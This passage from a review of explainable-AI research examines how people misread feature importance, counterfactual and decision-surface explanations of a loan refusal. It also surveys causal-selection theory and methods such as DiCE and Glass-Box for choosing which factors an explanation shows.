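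For every explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, one counterfactual gave a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29 as the smallest change that would have made a person low-risk. This implies that lowering the BMI to 29 would not have been enough without the change in glucose. The statement that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features for this person does not follow, so the correct answer was "cannot infer".

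| Explanation | What the open statement was about | Correct on the settled statement | Correct on the open statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | Whether raising a feature raises the risk | 68% | about 20% |
| Decision surface | Importance of the two features shown | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | Importance of the two features mentioned | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | Impact of features on the prediction | 50% | about 27% |

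The paper reports the 39 percent figure directly, and its regression coefficients imply the other three figures in the last column. Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, so the best result was only slightly better than guessing, and the others were worse. Participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements on average, although it was the right answer for four. They seem to have expected each explanation to contain the answer.

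Participants' readings of the decision surface maps are the clearest evidence that people assume a feature is important because it is shown. The researchers picked the two features for each map at random from those with any importance at all, so a feature could appear without ranking highly. Only about a quarter of participants recognised that the map did not show whether these two features were the most influential.

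### Confidence and its limits as a signal

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 72 for the settled statements and 67 for the open ones. On the settled statements, people with the right answer were more confident than people with the wrong one for all four types of explanation. On the open statements, people who had read too much into the explanation were more confident than those who had not, but the difference was statistically significant only for feature importance and model structure.

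The answer options may explain part of the reversal, because an unsure participant might choose "cannot infer". But Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident quarter of participants chose it only slightly more often than average, 1.95 times compared with 1.88. Either way, an applicant's confidence is a poor guide to whether she has over-interpreted an explanation.

Participants who did well on the statements that the explanation settled were about as likely as others to make mistakes on the ones it left open. More educated participants did somewhat better on both.

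The researchers conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. That conclusion is less certain than the finding that people over-interpret explanations, because each type of explanation came with different questions. Finding a point on a map is easier than working out what "smallest change" implies, which could account for much of the gap between 85 and 53 percent. People could also answer the open statement about feature importance from general knowledge, since many will have heard that diabetes risk rises with weight and age. The "correct" answer for model structure is debatable too, because someone who can see the whole tree could calculate a feature's importance after choosing a definition and a reference.

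The comparison between decision surfaces and counterfactuals is fairer. In the decision-tree version, the open statement had the same wording for both. Significantly more people overall avoided the mistake with counterfactuals, but about six in ten still did not.

### Importance mistaken for cause

A loan applicant needs to know only how the lender's software responds, but someone who wants to avoid diabetes needs to know what affects the disease, because lowering the predicted risk does not necessarily lower the actual risk. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, found that some people overlook this difference. They interviewed 32 people without technical training in the Vancouver area about four uses of AI: estimating a house price, predicting diabetes risk, judging a self-driving car and identifying birds. Participants chose the explanations they would find useful from cards showing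 mock-ups.

All participants found feature attribution easy to understand. But when they wanted to improve a result, some treated the features with the longest bars as the causes to work on. One saw that body weight ranked above exercise and decided to change their diet instead of going to the gym every day. The model may reflect only that heavier people have diabetes more often, which doesn't show how much any one person would gain by losing weight.

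That participant also treated weight and exercise as separate options, although exercise can affect weight. Another planned to focus on blood sugar and ignore calorie intake because calorie intake had a lower score. Jin and colleagues describe this as assuming that features are independent. In the loan example, the assumption is harmless for the score, because the points add up, but not for the decision, which changes only if both income and savings change.

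The interviews show that people make these mistakes, but the researchers give no counts, so we can't tell how often. The cards also contained invented results, so nobody was acting on a real prediction. Some participants reasoned more carefully. One, looking at a curve of house price against floor area, pointed out that a smaller house could sell for more if it was much newer.

A few participants also confused counterfactuals with attributions, because the cards for both highlighted features. This matches the mistake most people made in the larger experiment, and suggests that highlighting the changes in a counterfactual may encourage the confusion.

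### One case mistaken for the whole model

The applicant may also draw conclusions about other people from her own explanation. After learning that late payments lowered her score the most, she might tell a friend that the lender refuses anyone who pays late. But an applicant whose only shortcoming is late payments scores 70 and gets the loan.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) studied how well people can work out a model's general behaviour from explanations of single cases. Participants played private lenders on a loan application website. A model made of 100 decision trees predicted each applicant's risk of default from seven features. A table showed 16 applicants at a time, with red shading for feature values that raised the predicted risk and blue for those that lowered it, based on SHAP values. Participants could load more applicants or enter an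 imaginary one to see the prediction.

Forty people took part with a researcher present, and 107 took part online on their own. They explored the table, wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and then saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant they thought they also understood exact amounts and possible interactions.

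| | With a researcher | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating after exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Average rating after seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Participants whose rating fell between the two | 63% | 72% |
| Average correct answers out of 8 | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Random guessing would give 1.86 correct answers, so people had learned something, but much less than they thought. The online participants had already rated their understanding at 4.33 when they had seen only the predictions and no explanations.

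Six participants thought aloud as they worked. They looked for patterns in the colours and remembered them as rules of thumb, often based on a few cases. One rule, that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, left out the effect of another feature. Several people found it hard to tell whether an unusual case was an exception or showed how the model worked.

Most people would think less of their understanding after getting five questions out of eight wrong, so the fall in ratings is unsurprising in itself. Taking the test did not significantly lower the ratings until people saw their results. Writing down an explanation lowered them only when a researcher was present. Chromik and colleagues asked people to work out the model's general behaviour, so the study shows how difficult this is but does not measure how often people try it unprompted. Everyone had explanations before the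 test, so the study can't show whether people would have predicted better or worse without them.

People also make the opposite mistake. The bar chart in the experiment with 200 people showed each feature's importance to the model as a whole, but many participants used it to judge how features affect individual predictions.

### Learning from many counterfactuals

People can still learn something useful from explanations. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found that counterfactuals improved people's predictions of the decisions of a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses units drunk, body weight, drinking time, sex and whether the person has a full stomach.

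The experiment had 127 participants. In a training phase, they predicted the app's decision for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each prediction. A third of the participants also saw a counterfactual, for example that John, who drank 4 units, would have been under the limit with 3. Another third saw a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." The rest saw only the decision. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions for 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

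Over both phases, people answered correctly 63.6 percent of the time with counterfactuals, 61.4 percent with causal explanations and 59.0 percent with no explanation. Only the difference between counterfactuals and no explanation was statistically significant. It amounts to about two more correct answers in every 40.

Counterfactuals can help people predict a model's decisions even though people misread them as rankings, because predicting a decision and ranking its causes are different tasks. A counterfactual gives a reader a second example just across the threshold, and many of these would help her learn roughly where the threshold is. She could learn this for each feature without finding out which feature matters most.

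In principle, people could also learn about importance in this way. If one unit of alcohol often changes the decision but 15 minutes of drinking time rarely does, an attentive reader could conclude that the decision is more sensitive to units. Warren and colleagues did not ask participants to rank the features, so their study can't show whether anyone did this. Counting how often each feature was mentioned would have misled participants, since the researchers used eight cases for each of the five features. An applicant who receives a single counterfactual about her own refusal has even less evidence about which features matter most.

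The counterfactual group was also more satisfied with its explanations than the causal group, and trusted the app more. The two groups differed more clearly in these ratings than in accuracy, so a reader's satisfaction is weak evidence that she has learned how a system works.

### Why a mentioned cause seems significant

Xuan and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias leads people to assume that a feature in an explanation must be the most important one. Research on conversation offers another possible reason. When people explain something, their choice of which cause to mention conveys information, and listeners are used to drawing conclusions from it.

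Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2021), in *Inference From Explanation*, give the example of Suzy, who has to pass tests in anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. Her flatmate knows that she is good at one subject and bad at the other, but not which is which. Suzy says that she got in because she passed anatomy. Most people would conclude that anatomy is her weak subject, although she hasn't said so.

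The flatmate reaches this conclusion by asking which situation would make Suzy's remark natural. Speakers tend to mention the more unusual of two causes when both were needed, and the more usual one when either would have been enough. A listener who knows this can infer the situation from the cause mentioned.

In the first experiment, 154 people watched animations in which two causes led to an outcome. In one version, two balls had to get past barriers, one of which stopped most balls, to knock a third ball through a gate. In another, two employees set off a motion detector, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. Participants then learned which cause a man had given for a similar event, and judged whether it was the usual or the unusual one. On a scale where 100 meant certainly unusual, their answers averaged 85 when the outcome required both causes and 41 when either would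 have been enough.

The second experiment, with 143 people, tested the reverse inference. Participants knew which cause was unusual and had to judge whether both had been needed. When choosing explanations themselves, 87 percent had picked the unusual cause if both were needed and 33 percent if either was enough. If both situations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

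P(both needed | unusual cause mentioned) = 0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725

Participants' average judgement was 74 out of 100, very close to this. When Ben mentioned the usual cause, the same rule gives 0.13 ÷ (0.13 + 0.67), or about 16 percent, and participants averaged 27. They drew the right conclusion, but less firmly than the rule would justify. (The paper gives 27.5 percent for this case, which seems to be a slip.)

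People also tended to assume that Ben chose causes the way they would. This assumption is reasonable if the speaker is a person with similar habits, but a program may choose features for different reasons. Suppose an applicant's only shortcomings are late payments and a low income, and she would have got the loan had she lacked just one of them. If a loan officer blames her low income, she can reasonably infer that low income is the more unusual problem among the lender's applicants. She cannot infer this if a program picked income at random from the two possible counterfactuals.

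Kirfel and colleagues did not study explanations from software, so this is only a plausible account of the misreadings. It also doesn't fully explain why people take a mentioned feature to be the most important. Suzy needed to pass both tests equally, and her remark suggests only that passing anatomy was less expected. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, have since developed a formal theory of explanation as communication. But people's choices of which causes to mention are not entirely predictable, even by other people. *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 284 participants had to work out what had happened and choose which causes to mention. Their preferences departed from the predictions in important ways.

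### Warnings and second explanations

A lender could try to prevent false conclusions by stating what its explanation leaves out. Jin and colleagues suggest warning people that changing an important feature may not change the outcome in the real world, but they did not test such a warning.

The experiment with 200 people offers some indirect evidence, because each explanation came with a short description of what it showed. The bar chart was described as showing how important each feature was "overall" to the model, yet most participants still read more into it. The descriptions did not include the false conclusions people might draw, so an explicit warning could work better.

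Xuan and colleagues doubt that warnings are enough, because an explanation leaves out far more than anyone could list and readers may not know how to apply a stated limit. But the lender needs to address only the conclusions that people are likely to draw. After the sentence about income and savings, it could add that other factors may have counted more and that there may be other ways to qualify. It is harder to predict whether applicants would take this into account, because people readily draw conclusions from which cause an explanation mentions.

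Even if the warning works, the applicant still doesn't know which factors counted most. Xuan and colleagues therefore propose combining explanations that fill each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual and a chart of feature importance, but they leave testing this to future work. The chart would have to show importance for the applicant's own case, because she might mistake a global chart, like the one in their experiment, for a ranking of her own shortcomings. If she saw the deductions of 30, 20, 15 and 5 points next to the counterfactual, she could tell that it doesn't mention changing the factor with the largest deduction.

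The lender could also let the applicant test her understanding. In the study of private lenders, 85 percent of those with a researcher present and 69 percent of those online agreed that the exercise helped them judge how well they understood the model. Chromik and colleagues did not retest the participants, so the exercise may have made them more cautious without improving their understanding. But a test question can also give the applicant missing information. The lender could ask whether clearing up her late payments would be enough to get the loan. If she had read the counterfactual as a ranking, she would probably say no, and the correct answer would show her another way to qualify.

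## How an explainer selects a few factors for the reader

Readers draw conclusions from which factors an explanation mentions, so a lender that shortens its explanation needs a sound way to choose which factors to keep. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people make this choice when they explain things to one another, and some software methods use their findings.

### How people choose among causes

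A car crash at a junction has many causes. One driver crossed on a red light, neither driver met heavy traffic earlier in the journey, and someone invented the car. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) uses this example to introduce causal selection, which means singling out one of an event's many causes as the important one. This differs from finding the causes. Knowing that a forest fire needed both lightning and oxygen doesn't by itself explain why people say that the lightning caused it.

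John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that people have no good grounds for calling only one of them the cause. Germund Hesslow was among those who replied, in 1988, that people choose by common criteria. He argued that an explanation is informative only if it goes beyond what the listener already believes, a point that Mittelstadt and colleagues take up. Everyone assumes that there is oxygen in the air, so mentioning it adds nothing.

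*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) groups the most common criteria under three headings. The first is abnormality. People explaining a crash are more likely to mention an unexpected lane change than that the car was doing 75 mph on a highway. The second is changeability, which favours things someone could have done differently, such as driving drunk. The third is relevance to what the listener wants to know. Miller points out that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which narrows the choice of factors. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her and approved her neighbour, the explainer can leave out any shortcoming they share.

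Explainers also keep explanations simple, because a listener can follow only a limited number of causes. When events form a chain, people tend to name an event near the end as the cause. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), they go further back if an earlier event is a human action or is abnormal.

These criteria can point to different factors in the loan refusal. The applicant's low income is her most abnormal shortcoming, since none of the lender's other applicants has a low income. She can change only her income and savings. Her late payments give the simplest explanation, because she would have got the loan without them.

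### A formal account of causal selection

Quillien and Lucas propose that people judge causes in two steps. People first imagine other ways the event could have unfolded, favouring possibilities that are likely in general and close to what happened. They then judge how strongly each cause is associated with the outcome across those possibilities, in many cases by something like a correlation.

In the running example, Alice draws a ball from each of two boxes. The first box holds one green ball and nine black ones, and the second holds four blue balls and six black ones. She wins only if both balls are coloured. She draws a green ball and a blue ball, and wins.

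To apply the theory, suppose each draw has a 50 percent chance of staying the same in an imagined round, and otherwise Alice draws again from the same box. She then gets green in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55 percent, of imagined rounds, and blue in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70 percent. The table shows how strongly each draw correlates with winning under the original rule and under a rule that lets her win with either coloured ball.

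| Rule of the game | Green ball | Blue ball |
|---|---|---|
| Both coloured balls needed | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Either coloured ball enough | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Replacing the even chance with other values short of certainty gives the same order. The rarer green ball counts as more of a cause when Alice needs both balls, and the more common blue ball does when either is enough. Kirfel and colleagues found the same pattern in the causes people chose to mention.

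The same calculation works for the loan. Among the lender's other applicants, six in ten have late payments, a third have low savings, none has a low income, and all are new in their jobs. If these shortcomings vary independently, refusal correlates at 0.71 with late payments, 0.40 with low savings and 0.28 with low income. Time in the job never varies, so it cannot count as a cause. Low income ranks below low savings even though it is rarer and loses her more points. Once she has late payments, either of the two is enough for a refusal, so the more common one correlates more strongly with refusal. A program that named the most unusual feature would therefore choose differently from the people it was meant to imitate.

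Quillien and Lucas found that data from earlier studies fit both their theory and some rival theories, but their four new experiments favoured their own theory. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) reports a further test in a realistic situation with uncertain causal links and both near and distant causes. A new model called the Exogenous Sampler did as well as the leading models and also specified the mental steps involved, though all the models had some failures.

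The theory describes which cause people find most important once they know how the causes work. Quillien and Lucas suggest that judging causes this way is useful because it picks out causes that will matter again in other situations. Late payments are such a cause, but this applicant cannot undo hers.

### Whether software should select as people do

Miller argues that researchers who build explanation software mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. The experts who best understand a model are poorly placed to judge what other people will find useful. People also tend to attribute human traits to software, so they are likely to expect the kind of explanation a person would give. He concludes that designers should start from what is known about how people explain things. For example, people choose which causes to mention, and they find causes more satisfying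 than probabilities.

*Explainable AI* argues more narrowly that selection can simplify an explanation when there are more than a handful of causes, but may not be worthwhile if the model is simple or a chart can show many causes at once. By this standard, the lender could show the applicant all four deductions, but would have more reason to select if its scorecard had 20.

One weakness in the argument from human habits of explanation is that those habits may not serve the listener well. Miller himself says that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer's choice can change which features the recipient thinks are important, and that a malicious explainer could use this to discourage complaints. For example, a company could attribute a decision to someone's postcode when the postcode stands in for a legally protected characteristic.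 The explanation could be true of the model and still hide the reason to object. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend explanations that people can question and argue with, so that the explainer's first selection isn't final.

Even an honest explainer could go wrong by selecting what readers like. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) analysed responses that 698 people in the United States gave in 2022. Each person read about one of six situations, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis, and ranked six explanations of the decision. One listed all the causes. Four gave only a minimal set, for instance as a counterfactual or as a comparison with someone who got the opposite result. The sixth described a similar person in full.

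Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation highest for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness and trust. For the refused loan, they preferred the counterfactual and the comparison with a person who got the loan, so Miller's case for selection is better supported for loans than in general. But the decisions were invented, and the study did not test what participants had understood.

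About a fifth of participants justified their rankings by referring to particular features, often ones they already believed to be important. In the loan scenario, participants mentioned employment and income 17 times each, with comments such as "income matters." A lender that selected factors to match such beliefs would list the low income of the applicant in this report first, although her late payments counted for more.

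### Cutting the list

Software most often ranks the features by their weight in the prediction and shows the top few. The number shown, usually called k, is a design choice.

If k is 1, the applicant hears only about her late payments, and if k is 2, she also hears about her low income. These two factors happen to be enough for a refusal whatever her other features are, but the ranking doesn't guarantee this, and she couldn't tell it from the list. The list would also leave out savings, which are part of her other way to get the loan.

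A fixed k also ignores how close the features are in importance. A list of two leaves out low savings, which rank 5 points below the second feature, and would leave them out even if the gap were 1 point. The lender could instead show as many features as it takes to cover, say, 80 percent of the lost points. Late payments and income cover 71 percent, so the list would also include savings. The length then varies with the case, but the 80 percent threshold is as arbitrary as k.

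### Choosing the smallest or easiest change

Counterfactual methods select by a different standard, because they look for the smallest change that would alter the decision. Wachter and colleagues turned this into a search for an altered case c that minimises

λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

Here x is the person's actual record, f(c) is the model's output for the altered case c, and T is the output she needs. The first term penalises altered cases whose outputs miss T, and a larger λ increases the penalty. The second term, d, is the distance between the altered case and the actual one, so it keeps the changes small.

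The distance has to combine changes in pounds, years and numbers of late payments on one scale. A common solution is to divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the middle value. If that is £10,000 for income, a raise of £5,000 counts as 0.5. This shows how large a change is compared with the differences between people, but not how hard it is to make. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, note that getting a new degree is difficult no matter how common degrees are. They therefore let users set a weight for each feature, limit its range or keep it fixed.

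These settings determine which factors the loan applicant sees. If every change counts equally, the search returns late payments, because that is one change, while income and savings would be two. If she marks late payments as impossible to change, it returns income and savings.

The smallest total change may also not be the one that alters the fewest features. With a more finely graded model, either one large raise or a small raise plus slightly higher savings might be enough. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, describes two ways to handle such conflicts. One takes a weighted sum of the criteria. The other applies them in order of priority, for example by first excluding impossible changes and then looking for the smallest change among the rest.

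Laugel and colleagues tried several ways of combining the same two criteria, closeness to the original case and similarity to real data. The resulting counterfactuals were widely scattered on both of their small datasets. The researchers also point out that a weighted sum can produce a compromise that fully satisfies neither criterion, and that users may not realise this. A priority order is easier to state, and some methods let the user set it.

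An applicant could also rank whole sets of changes instead of criteria. Suppose the lender lowered the pass mark to 50, so that she needed 20 more points. She could then clear up her late payments, raise her income, or both build up her savings and stay longer in her job. She might prefer the last option, although it involves the most changes, because she would only have to wait and put money aside. Ranking sets also lets her consider how changes affect each other, such as a raise that makes saving easier, which she could not do by giving each feature a fixed difficulty score. But four features give 15 possible sets of changes, so she could only be expected to rank the few that would get her the loan.

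### Offering several different options

If the lender doesn't know what the applicant can change, it can give her several counterfactuals and let her choose. They need to differ from one another, since three versions of the same advice are no better than one. DiCE, the software that Mothilal and colleagues developed, searches for a whole set of k counterfactuals at once. It minimises

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

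where cᵢ is one of the counterfactuals and y is the desired outcome.

The first term penalises options that would not change the decision. When the desired outcome is approval, the penalty is max(0, 1 − the model's raw output), where a raw output of 0 corresponds to a 50 percent probability of approval. The penalty reaches zero at a raw output of 1, or a probability of about 73 percent. The term therefore does not push DiCE towards options with a probability near 100 percent, which would require larger changes than the applicant needs.

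The second term is the average distance between the options and the person's actual record. It favours small changes, as in the earlier method.

The third term rewards diversity, and its minus sign means more diversity lowers the total. K is a table of similarities in which the entry for two options is 1/(1 + the distance between them). Its determinant, det(K), is 0 if two options are identical and rises as they move apart. For two options a distance d apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)².

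The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the three terms. Mothilal and colleagues set them to 0.5 and 1 after trying different values.

In the loan example, the distance is the share of the four features that differ, and the first term is zero for every option that gets the loan. With the original pass mark of 60, three of the possible pairs compare as follows.

| First option | Second option | Average distance from her record | Diversity | Total |
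|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | Late payments and time in job | 0.375 | 0.36 | −0.17 |
| Late payments | Income and savings | 0.375 | 0.67 | −0.49 |
| Late payments | Income, savings and time in job | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

The first pair scores worst because its options are nearly the same. The second pair contains the applicant's two minimal counterfactuals, but the third scores slightly better because an unnecessary change in her time in the job makes its options more different. With these weights, the method would give her advice that includes a wait she doesn't need.

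Mothilal and colleagues added a clean-up step that restores slightly changed features to their original values as long as the decision stays changed. The step covers only continuous features, so it would not remove the extra change if the lender recorded time in the job only as short or long, but putting less weight on diversity would.

Tests of DiCE used four datasets, covering income, re-offending and two kinds of credit, with 500 cases in the main comparison. Nearly all the options it generated would have changed the decision, even when it generated ten per case. On Lending Club loans, its sets of options were up to eleven times as diverse in continuous features as those of other methods. The options were also further from the person's actual record, because making options more diverse tends to make them less close to it.

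Some of the options were useless as advice but could support a complaint, like the counterfactual in Huang and Grote's example. There, a model would have refused a person bail but would have granted it if the person had been white. Letting users exclude features they can't change would improve the advice but could also remove this kind of evidence.

The study used a simple program in place of users. The program guessed the model's decisions from the options and did about as well as LIME. This shows that the options contained useful information, but not that people could use it.

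Laugel and colleagues argue that diversity helps people choose only if they can see how the options differ. They distinguish three ways options can differ. Options can involve different actions, usually changes to different features, different values for a feature, such as two sizes of raise, or different trade-offs between criteria, such as fewer changes or smaller ones.

An applicant can easily see the difference between clearing up late payments and raising her income and savings. She has little use for two options that both involve income and savings and differ by a few hundred pounds. If one option differs only by being more typical of the lender's past customers, she probably won't notice. Most of the methods in the review still define diversity by feature values, which Laugel and colleagues think is mainly useful to developers who want to learn where a model's decisions change. They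 reached this conclusion by reasoning, not by testing it with users, but it suggests checking whether each option can have a short label that distinguishes it from the others. Asking for more options doesn't help once the real alternatives run out, and this applicant has only two.

### Selecting features people understand

Even a well-chosen factor explains little if the reader does not know what it is. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) proposed accounting for this before training the model. They asked people to rate how well they understood each feature, including what it means, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. They then took the ten features most useful for prediction and trained a model on the five that people understood best. They did not ask anyone to judge the resulting explanations in this first study.

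A follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, used one dataset about telecom customers who might switch provider and another about physical signs of smoking. For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five best-understood features from a list of eight or nine informative ones. In the smoking data, the second model used age and weight instead of a liver enzyme and a measure of kidney function.

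Choosing better-understood features hardly affected accuracy. With the understandable features, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes) was 75.3 percent in the telecom data and 75.5 percent in the smoking data. With the most informative features, it was 75.4 percent in both. Limiting the model to five features may have reduced accuracy more in the smoking data, where a model using all 24 features averaged 83.1 percent, though with different settings. There was no such loss in the telecom data.

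Readers' judgements depended on how the researchers asked. When 59 people rated the explanations separately on a scale from 10 to 50, the explanations with understandable features scored only 1.03 points higher for the telecom data and 0.08 for the smoking data, and neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw the two explanations side by side and chose the one they understood better. They preferred the one with understandable features an estimated 64.5 percent of the time for telecom and about 71.5 percent for smoking. People may notice a small difference more easily in a direct comparison, but someone who receives only one explanation may not benefit much from understandable features. Neither test measured whether people had understood the explanations correctly.

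This approach avoids the main objection to selecting the factors readers like. The model uses only the five features, so the explanation has no others to leave out. But the lender has to choose this approach before building its model, and it is worthwhile only if the simpler model is accurate enough.

### Predicting what a reader will find relevant

Lai and colleagues developed a way to select factors for an existing model, in order to address over-reliance, which means following a model when it is wrong. Explanations should help people notice a model's mistakes, but Lai and colleagues cite several studies, including work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors, in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. This may be because people find explanations tiring to read and take their mere presence as a sign that the model is trustworthy.

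One method asks people for their opinions on a small number of examples, then uses the answers to predict which features readers will want to see in new cases. The question people are asked depends on the purpose of the explanation. A loan officer might rank features by their importance for judging risk, while an applicant would say which ones she could change. An engineer looking for faults would name features that the model should not be using.

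The researchers tested the method on film reviews. A language model predicted whether each review was positive or negative, and LIME identified the ten words that mattered most to the prediction. They trained the model on only 200 reviews, so that it would make enough mistakes to study. It was right 85.2 percent of the time. The selection worked as follows:

1. People looked at ten reviews, chosen because their important words also appeared in many others.
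2. They either wrote down the words they considered important or said whether they agreed with the words the software had highlighted.
3. A second, much simpler model learned from about 100 of these judgements to predict whether a person would consider a word relevant. It worked from numerical representations of the words' meanings, so it could also judge words that the person had not seen.
4. For each new review, the software kept the colour on the words that this model predicted to be relevant and turned the other highlighted words grey.

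In the first experiment, 118 people judged 20 new reviews with the AI's help. One group saw all the highlighted words in colour. The other two groups saw a selection based on their own input. One of these groups wrote down words, and the other agreed or disagreed with the software's highlights. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews.

Selection had no statistically significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance. Both groups that gave input found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but also found the work more mentally demanding. The quality of the input differed greatly between the two groups. People who reacted to highlighted words marked an average of 51.9 different words as relevant, compared with 11.1 for those who came up with their own. The second group mostly listed positive words, and applying their input often greyed out useful words such as "best".

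Everyone in this experiment saw the same 20 reviews, and most of their mistakes were on two of them. The second experiment, with 161 people, therefore gave some participants randomly chosen reviews. The researchers also made one selection for all readers, based on the majority view of the people in the first experiment who had reacted to highlighted words. The table shows the results for the random reviews.

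| | All words in colour | Irrelevant words in grey |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the AI overall | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Judging from the figures, people agreed with the AI about equally often when it was right (94 percent of the time without selection and 95 percent with it), so they had not simply become more sceptical. Participants who saw the original 20 reviews again did not improve, and their results tended slightly in the other direction, so the benefit depends on which reviews people see.

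When the selection used other people's input, participants still felt they understood the AI better, but they did not find it more useful or the task more demanding than without selection. Lai and colleagues conclude that people in the first experiment rated the AI as more useful because they had some control over it, and that the extra effort came from giving the input. This is a reasonable reading, but it compares two separate experiments, and no experiment randomly assigned people to their own input or someone else's.

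Selection probably improved people's judgements because it made the highlighted words a better guide to the review. When the AI was wrong, 43.5 percent of the highlighted words supported the correct answer with selection, compared with 35.9 percent without it. But selection also risks hiding why the AI made a mistake. It removed the highlighting from words such as "this" and "to", which don't indicate whether a review is positive but had contributed to the wrong prediction. People may therefore have been partly mistaken in feeling that they understood the AI better. The study did not test their understanding.

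The greyed-out words could be the most important ones for someone checking a model. In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a classifier of religious texts turned out to rely on the irrelevant words "Posting" and "Host". A reader would have called them irrelevant too, so this method would probably have greyed them out. Lai and colleagues recommend selecting for abnormality when the purpose is to find faults, which would highlight such words instead. They also chose to grey words out rather than delete them so that readers could still see which words the AI had used. When a complete account matters most, they suggest keeping the original explanation and adding extra highlighting to the relevant parts.

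Using other people's input saves each reader some work, but those people have to resemble the readers. A suitable group is easier to find for film reviews than for loans, because most people know which words express an opinion, while few know what predicts default. Finding one is even harder when an applicant wants to know what to change. Other applicants might be able to raise their incomes within months, but she may not be able to, so the lender would have to ask her.

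## Whether people choose well among explanations

A lender that cannot predict what the applicant will find relevant can let her choose, though this helps only if she chooses well. It could answer her questions one at a time, offer her several counterfactuals, or show her the results of more than one method.

### What counts as a good choice

If the applicant wants to understand the refusal, she has chosen well if she can then answer questions about it correctly, such as whether a higher income alone would have been enough. If she wants to contest it, she has chosen well if the explanation leads her to an entry or feature worth disputing. She should pick the counterfactual about the late payments if they belong to another customer. If they are hers and she still wants the loan, she should pick the one about income and savings.

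A loan officer who gets advice from a model chooses well if she follows the advice when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. A data scientist with two conflicting attributions should rely on the one that answers her question about the model.

The applicant might prefer the shortest explanation, trust the one that matches her own opinion, and feel satisfied with both, yet learn nothing she can use. Her preferences are most informative about recourse, because she knows better than the lender how hard it would be for her to save more. They are much less informative about which explanation would help her find a mistake in her file.

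### Asking the model "why?"

Sokol and Flach built Glass-Box, a voice-operated program that lets people steer a counterfactual explanation by asking questions. It explains the predictions of a decision tree trained on data about German credit applicants. A plain "why?" returns the counterfactual with the fewest changes. "Why despite" returns one that leaves the features the user names unchanged, and "why given" returns one that includes them. Users can also ask "what if?" to test their own changes.

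The applicant in the loan example could use these questions as follows, if the program reported only counterfactuals without unnecessary changes.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why? | You would have got the loan without the late payments. |
| Why, despite my late payments? | You would have got it with a higher income and more savings. |
| Why, given my savings? | You would have got it with a higher income and more savings. |
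| Why, despite my late payments and my savings? | There is no such explanation. |
| What if only my income were higher? | The lender would still refuse you. |

The fourth answer is useful because it shows that she has to address at least one of the two, late payments or savings. She can learn all this without seeing any importance scores, but she has to keep asking. If she stops after the first answer, she knows only about the late payments.

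Glass-Box also answers "Is the decision fair?" by looking for a counterfactual that changes a protected feature. Its developers had to mark the protected features by hand. Such a question suits someone who wants to contest a decision, and she does not have to guess which feature to ask about.

Sokol and Flach collected informal feedback from 6 people with general knowledge of AI at a conference and 11 visitors to a research festival. Many were satisfied with the answers and said that the personalised explanations, unlike the default one, gave them the information they wanted. Some worried that they could not argue with the program or persuade it that their case was more complicated. The researchers approached only people who had shown interest, and the users played fictional applicants, so the feedback doesn't show whether anyone chose well.

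Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, ran a more formal test of counterfactuals shaped by the user's input. In an online game, participants had to put together a healthy diet of plants for an alien, a task nobody could know about beforehand. Of 101 participants, 70 completed it successfully, including 24 in a control group that got no explanations. The others received counterfactuals based on their input, either from DiCE or from the researchers' own method, UFCE. UFCE's explanations improved performance, understanding, satisfaction and trust, and people followed its suggestions more than DiCE's.

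This is evidence that some explanations help people with an unfamiliar task, but weaker evidence that choice helps. Every group that received counterfactuals also gave input, so the benefit could have come from the explanations alone.

### The test that Sokol and Flach proposed

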